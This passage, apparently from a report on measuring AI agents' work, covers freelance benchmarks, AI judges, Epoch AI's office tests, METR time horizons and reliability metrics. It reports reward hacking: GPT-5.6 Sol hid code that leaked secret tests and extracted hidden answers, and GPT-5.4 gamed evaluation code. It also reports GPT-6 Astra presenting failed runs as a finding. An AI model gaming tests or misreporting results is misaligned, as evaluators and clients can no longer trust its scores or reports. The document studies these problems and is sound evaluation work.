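Mazeika and colleagues also measure how far agents reduce the cost of the whole collection, which they call autoflation. For each project, they take the agent's cost if an agent produced acceptable work for less than the freelancer's price. Otherwise they take the freelancer's price. The formula is:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost with the cheapest acceptable option for each project ÷ total cost with freelancers)

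Suppose a client has six projects that a freelancer would do for $600 each. An agent attempts all six at $150 each, Fable 5's maximum in July, and one result is acceptable. The formula counts $150 for that project and $600 for each of the other five. The total is $3,150 instead of $3,600, so autoflation is 12.5 per cent.

But the formula ignores the cost of failed attempts. The client in this example would pay $900 for the agent's six attempts and then $3,000 to freelancers for the five projects that failed. The total would be $3,900, 8 per cent more than hiring freelancers for all six projects.

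At these prices, trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds on more than a quarter of the projects ($150 ÷ $600). Fable 5's rate of about 16 per cent would be too low, while Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 per cent would be high enough if it cost no more to run. Many attempts probably cost less than the maximum, which would lower the success rate needed to save money.

The client also has to find out which deliverables are good. The benchmark's judges take about 11 minutes to check a deliverable against a professional's version, which a real client doesn't have. Without one, an expert could take much longer to check a set of architectural drawings, and a client who is not an expert may accept bad work.

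### Why were AI judges too generous?

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, a model that grades another model's work. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate on four older agents' work matched the human judges' rate of 3.3 per cent, then used it to grade two newer models' work.

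| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (about 43) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (about 45) | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable settings gave similar errors of roughly 2.5 to 3 times. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), so it could help a developer see whether a new model is better than the last one. But anyone who used it to decide how much work to give to agents would have expected two to three times as many usable results as they got.

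In one project, the client sent a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A professional would build a 3D model of the room and produce the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 instead made a good-looking picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the model in the right program and look around inside it to discover this. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges fail at this because operating professional software is one of the things today's agents do worst, whether they are doing the work or grading it.

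The critic in the new harness may have made the problem worse. An agent that revises its work until an AI critic approves it removes only the flaws that an AI can detect, so an AI judge would find little wrong with work in which a person could still find many flaws. The judge's strictness was set using work from older agents, which probably had no such critic.

Hong found a related bias in Epoch AI's tests, where models preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety also cites GDPval, OpenAI's collection of job tasks. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI does not treat the grader as a full replacement for experts.

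### What if a person gives feedback?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can replace a freelancer, so the agent gets no help. Upwork, the freelance marketplace, published its own index in November 2025 to test how much help matters. It chose more than 300 real jobs that clients had posted on the site, all fairly simple and well-defined, that agents had a reasonable chance of completing. Human experts reviewed the agents' work and told them what to fix.

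Upwork found that the agents often failed when working alone, even on these easier jobs, and that expert feedback raised their completion rates by up to 70 per cent. This appears to be a relative increase. If so, a 70 per cent increase would take an agent from completing 30 per cent of jobs alone to 51 per cent with feedback.

Upwork earns money when clients hire people through its site, so it has an interest in finding that agents need human experts. The result is still believable, since most people's work also improves after a review. But an expert who can explain what is wrong with a drawing can often correct it too. The client saves money only if giving feedback takes much less time than doing the job.

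Feedback helped less at Epoch AI in February 2026. Anson Ho, a researcher there, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written himself, about how well people had predicted AI progress in 2025. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover. Ho gave the model about forty comments over two rounds. It added graphs and links, but other errors appeared and the writing was still stiff. Ho decided it would be easier to start from scratch.

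### Epoch AI tests agents on its own work

Ho's article was one of three tasks in Epoch AI's small trial of its own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would put in on a normal working day. The coding agent Claude Code built a working copy of the economic model's website, but the copy's predictions differed greatly from the original's, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios.

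Ho publishes an article by moving the finished text from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and the newsletter service Substack, which takes him about two hours. Claude struggled even to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

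Ho gave agents a 5 to 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026. He expected that chance to reach 50 per cent by late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for publishing and around the start of 2029 for the article. These are one person's guesses about his own job, but he made them before the later tests.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

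Epoch AI's evaluation, unlike the Remote Labor Index, used rubrics. Each rubric lists what a human employee's work would have to get right, and people grade the model's work against it by hand. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 per cent.

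The best models did well on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. They had more trouble when they had to use judgement or learn a style from examples. In one task, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one. The model put so much information in its graph that the main point was hard to find, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with clearly defined work.

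### Why is 65 per cent of a rubric still a failed task?

Hong and colleagues point out that a partial score does not mean a client could use that share of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected any of the models' work, or sent it back for changes, if a human employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned most of their points on the easier parts of each task. In research design, for example, they could suggest promising topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

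One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows how a single error can spoil a lot of good work. In a pilot experiment to evaluate other models, it had to set a token budget, which limits how much text each model can produce in a run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can use up the budget before they reach an answer. GPT-6 Astra set the budget too low, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

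Suppose 78 of 100 runs produced an answer, and 60 of those answers were correct. Accuracy is 60 per cent if the missing answers count as wrong, and 77 per cent if they are excluded. Neither number is reliable, because nobody knows how the models would have done in the other 22 runs with a larger budget. The missing answers might also be concentrated in models that reason at length, so the experiment could rank those models too low.

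Suppose a rubric for this experiment has ten items worth one point each. The agent earns eight points for asking a sensible question, choosing suitable models and test questions, writing code that works, saving the data, making a clear chart, explaining its method and writing well. It loses one point for not investigating the missing answers and another because its main conclusion is wrong. It scores 80 per cent, but its report will mislead anyone who acts on it.

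Fixing the report would take more than 20 per cent of the original effort. Someone would first have to notice the problem, which is difficult from the polished chart and conclusion alone. They would then have to raise the budget, pay for the runs again, redo the analysis and rewrite the findings. A good researcher would probably have avoided this by looking at a few of the empty results, because when an experiment returns nothing a fifth of the time, the setup is usually at fault.

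Partial credit is still useful because under a strict pass rule, every model in Epoch AI's test would have scored close to zero, and nobody could have seen which was closest to being useful. A rise from 40 to 65 per cent may also mean a person has fewer mistakes to correct. But it doesn't show how long the corrections take, and the number of usable results may not change until a model gets almost everything right. Programmers have the same problem when code passes its automatic tests but a project's maintainers would refuse to merge it.

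A rubric can also leave out something important. The Remote Labor Index gave up on rubrics because work could satisfy every item and still be unacceptable. Epoch AI's graders know exactly how their organisation wants its charts and reports to look, so they can write better rubrics than an outsider could. Even so, a full score would need a final check that someone at Epoch AI would publish the work.

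Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from one of its test tasks because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Staff now partly automate this step in their daily work, which is good evidence of practical value.

Removing the task also lowers the published scores a little. Adding a chart task with a score of 100 per cent to 11 tasks that average 65 per cent would raise the average to about 68 per cent. More importantly, a test that drops each task once models can do it will always consist of tasks they can't do. If no model meets the standard on any of the remaining tasks, that is weak evidence about how much of the office's work AI has taken over.

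### The November results

Hong's November update covered six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. If the tasks and grading were the same as in October, the best Claude score rose by 17 points in under a month, while OpenAI's newer model did no better than GPT-6 Astra. With so few tasks, one or two unusually good or bad attempts could explain a noticeable part of such a change.

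None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models met Hong's lower standard, the quality that Epoch AI would expect from a contractor, when they analysed a data centre. An employer can use a contractor's work as long as a member of staff checks it and takes responsibility for the result, so work that meets the lower standard could save time well before an agent is ready to work alone.

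On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. More computing time might keep them from stopping too early, as it seems to have done in the Remote Labor Index, but it is less likely to help them recognise which findings matter.

Judges accepted Fable 5.2's work on 41.3 per cent of the freelance projects, but none of its work in Epoch AI's test met the employee standard. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a 41.3 per cent chance of success on each of 11 separate tasks would fail all of them only about 0.3 per cent of the time (0.587¹¹). Epoch AI's standard is probably stricter. The freelance judges spend a few minutes comparing the agent's work with one professional's, while Epoch AI's staff know the subject, care about the details and have to put their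 organisation's name on the result.

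## How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can handle, which judges' verdicts on a single floor plan or research report don't show. Difficulty is measured by how long a task takes a person, so an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran the first shop in Anthropic's office. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

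### From timed people to a curve

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that in the original study they earned extra money for speed or success, and their attempt counted as a failure if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours.

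METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because two is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so a step from one hour to two counts the same as a step from eight hours to sixteen:

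p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- p is the agent's chance of success
- t is the time the task takes a skilled person
- h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1 ÷ √n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

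Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The curve then predicts:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one. The curve reaches those odds when β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80 per cent horizon is 16 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours.

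This 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found among the models of early 2025. The gap appears wider for Claude Opus 4.6, where METR's figures imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours. The 80 per cent horizon is more useful to an employer who can't accept failure half the time, though it still allows one failure in five.

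On the example curve, the 99 per cent horizon would be just under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### Human working time, not running time

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, an agent would finish a 16-hour task in four hours.

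An agent can also run for months without having a horizon of months. Luna has managed Andon Market since April, but much of its work is short jobs, such as answering an email or ordering candles. METR counts something as one long task only if it is hard to split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair may reveal a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. Managing a shop falls between the two. Luna could order candles without knowing much about last month, but it would need to remember the staff handbook to deal fairly with a late employee.

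The people METR times know little about the project when they begin, like a new employee or an outside contractor. Someone who had worked on the same software for years would probably finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. The 50 per cent success rate at an agent's horizon is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon every time and failed another third every time.

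### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The new tasks raised METR's estimates for recent models and lowered those for older ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. These changes made the trend steeper. The last column below shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at the new rate.

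| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figure since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the tasks rather than the models. The starting year affects a forecast more than the task set does.

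A later check suggests that the growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from one or two people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If the human times were systematically too long or too short by the usual difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, but the growth rate would stay much the same because old and new models would shift together. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

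### The latest estimates, and why the tasks are running out

The first five rows below are METR's estimates from January 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from METR's June 2026 report.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
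| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

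The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. In March METR found that its software had made every curve slightly too flat, and the correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

The intervals widen as the models improve. The top of the interval is about three times the bottom for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than twelve times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.6. To estimate the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent usually fails, but it has very few, and none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and reliably solved four of them. Beyond the longest tasks, the estimate depends only on the assumed shape of the curve.

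By early March, Cotra considered the enlarged task set nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons double every 131 days, raising the ceiling from 16 to 32 hours gains METR little more than four months, so models may solve the new tasks before the collection is finished.

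Progress has also been faster than people who follow it closely forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's best guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours by February. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra in November. That is at the top of Cotra's range, but the figure is rough and comes from a newer set of tasks.

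### How much depends on the analysis?

Alexander Barry examined this for METR in March 2026, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limit of the task set. The standard estimate for that model was 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
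| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The first change gives the agent more successes, yet it shortens the 50 per cent horizon. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is flatter. A flatter curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, where there are few data points to constrain it, so it reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without the easy failures, the curve becomes steeper, and the 80 per cent horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

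The human times contain a lot of error. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, because some appear that long only through error. If the longest tasks are shorter than METR thinks, the best models' horizons are shorter too. Barry's adjustment for this is very uncertain and could plausibly reduce those horizons by anything from nothing to 60 per cent.

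Another error, in the opposite direction, comes from METR leaving out people who failed a task. A task that half of people fail is probably harder than it looks from the times of those who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. Nobody yet knows which error is larger.

The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from a handful of machine learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry concludes that most reasonable choices lower the estimates for recent models but leave them within the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than the statistics.

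### When cheating decides the score

Reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, is another problem, and better statistics can't solve it. METR looks for it in the records of each evaluation using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

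| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

An agent might attempt a 20-hour task six times, solving it honestly once, failing once and cheating four times. Its success rate is 17 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if METR discards those runs, and 83 per cent if cheating counts as success. If it cheats all six times, discarding the runs leaves no data for that task. This happened with several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most about GPT-5.6 Sol.

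How to score runs in which the agent cheated depends on the purpose of the measurement. Failure is the sensible score for judging useful work, because a client who asked for working software can't use a program that merely fooled the tests. A safety evaluator wants to know what the model could do if it tried, and counting every such run as a failure may understate that ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes almost certainly overstates it, since finding a hidden answer can be far easier than doing 20 hours of engineering. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have done as well in those runs as in the others, which is doubtful if it tends to cheat when it gets stuck.

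METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the score partly depends on the harness and the task descriptions.

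METR apparently ran into a milder version of the problem a few months earlier, with GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the normal scoring rule and 13 hours when reward hacks count as successes. This is a weak source because it is an AI-generated news item. The scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of about two, compared with 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

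### Does the measure apply to other work?

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, a limit METR acknowledges. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a one-week horizon in programming could therefore have a horizon of an hour or less in another job. In some fields, task length may be a poor guide to difficulty, as it was in the Remote Labor Index.

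METR's tasks, like other automatically scored tasks, are tidier than most real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises this objection and notes that, at the time of METR's original study, no model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messier half of the tasks.

Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this objection and rated the longer tasks on 16 features that tend to make real work harder, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This suggests that messiness lowers agents' horizons without stopping their growth. However, none of the tasks had more than eight of the 16 features, and Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have at least nine, so their result is little evidence about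 messier work. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Developers may also train their models on the kinds of tasks that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot*, written about the older task set, points out that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered most. Most of these were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, areas in which OpenAI was openly trying to improve its models. A developer could buy or generate similar exercises, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private, and Barry found that excluding the public ones changed most models' 50 per cent horizons by only 5 to 10 per cent. This is good evidence that models have not simply memorised answers, but practising on similar tasks would improve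 scores on private tasks too, and might not help with other work.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

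GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in METR's tests, so some of the rapid growth since then may come from models moving through this easy range of task lengths. The easy range can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve, because Fithian found that outside it, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the time horizons Naam derives from METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

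The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to estimate the newest models' METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and because the 80 per cent horizon shifts most when the analysis changes. Even so, the plausible errors in METR's method are factors of two or three, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Most of the gap probably reflects real differences between tidy tasks and the daily work of a research laboratory.

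### What METR measures now

METR still uses the time horizon but has added other kinds of evidence. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR's task collection now includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days), between METR's earlier figures for growth since 2023 and since 2024.

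The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks are small pieces of METR's own work, much like the office tasks that Epoch AI used, and the results showed a similar split between work with a checkable answer and work that needs an expert's opinion. A likely explanation, given by Newsroom America, is that developers improve models by rewarding them for correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics but difficult when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm.

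METR also studies AI use inside companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Newsroom America reports that METR concluded AI may have doubled the pace of progress. Such a study avoids the limits of a fixed task set because it covers whatever the staff are working on, but outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

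## How reliable are agents over many steps and repeated runs?

An agent with an average success rate of 80 per cent might always succeed on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other 20, or it might have an 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any task. An employer can learn which 80 tasks to give the first kind of agent, but someone has to check every result from the second.

Two measures separate these cases. If an agent has a chance p of success on a task and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts:

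- the chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- the chance that all of them succeed, called pass^k, is p^k

For the erratic agent, with p = 0.8 and k = 8, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁸, or over 99.9 per cent. The chance of eight successes is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. For the consistent agent, both figures are 80 per cent when averaged over the 100 tasks. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep one that passes the tests, while pass^k is more relevant to a company whose agent handles the same refund request from eight customers.

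### How errors compound

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a run. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes 100 steps with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

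number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that is 99 per cent accurate per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore make an agent useful for a job ten times as long.

But the formula greatly underestimates how well agents can run a business. A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes at least 3,000 messages, and at 99 per cent accuracy per message, the chance of a faultless year is less than one in a trillion. Agents still finish the year with a profit because they can repair most mistakes.

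Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a simple model with illustrative rather than measured rates to show how much repairing errors helps runs survive. At each step, a run without an error has a 3 per cent chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25 per cent chance of fixing an existing error at each step, about 60 per cent survive, even though the chance of picking up a new error stays the same.

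The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in total across 100 runs of 100 steps, and the mistakes fall at random, about 37 runs contain none. If the mistakes are instead concentrated in five runs, with 20 in each, the other 95 runs contain none, but those five probably fail badly.

In practice, agents' mistakes cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and biological data analysis, and found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This may be partly because some stretches of work are harder than others, but Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes can also cause further mistakes. They asked models to look up a number for each word they were given and keep a running total, then edited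 the record of earlier turns to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more often models added the next number incorrectly. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on feedback. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of the runs in which they made a mistake, and in 38.5 per cent of those runs they never noticed it. Programming agents often missed their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the software's responses exposed the problem. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. An agent running a shop gets less feedback than one writing a program, because no error message appears when it places a mistaken order, such as one for 3,000 rubber gloves.

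### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, borrow their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task
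- robustness: whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its actual success
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are

The tests covered 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, ending with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service requests from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times.

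Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and almost not at all on GAIA, where agents have to search the open web. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more realistically, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

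How far reliability lags depends partly on the scale. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these results:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Reduction in the shortfall from a perfect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 48% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.80 | 0.83 | 17% |

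Measured by the remaining shortfall, overall reliability nearly kept pace with accuracy, and consistency was what lagged.

An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. For each task, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. The least accurate agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, at 16.7 per cent, therefore has a consistency of 0.80, while an agent that is right half the time has 0.55. If a model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it three times out of five, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04.

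Counting only the tasks that an agent completes on every run avoids this problem. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once, but only 12 all five times. An evaluator who ran each task once could not have distinguished the tasks the model always passed from those it passed only sometimes.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Each model made 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or giving an employee access to an application. Software compared the company's records with the required result, so an attempt failed if the agent changed anything it should have left alone.

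| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
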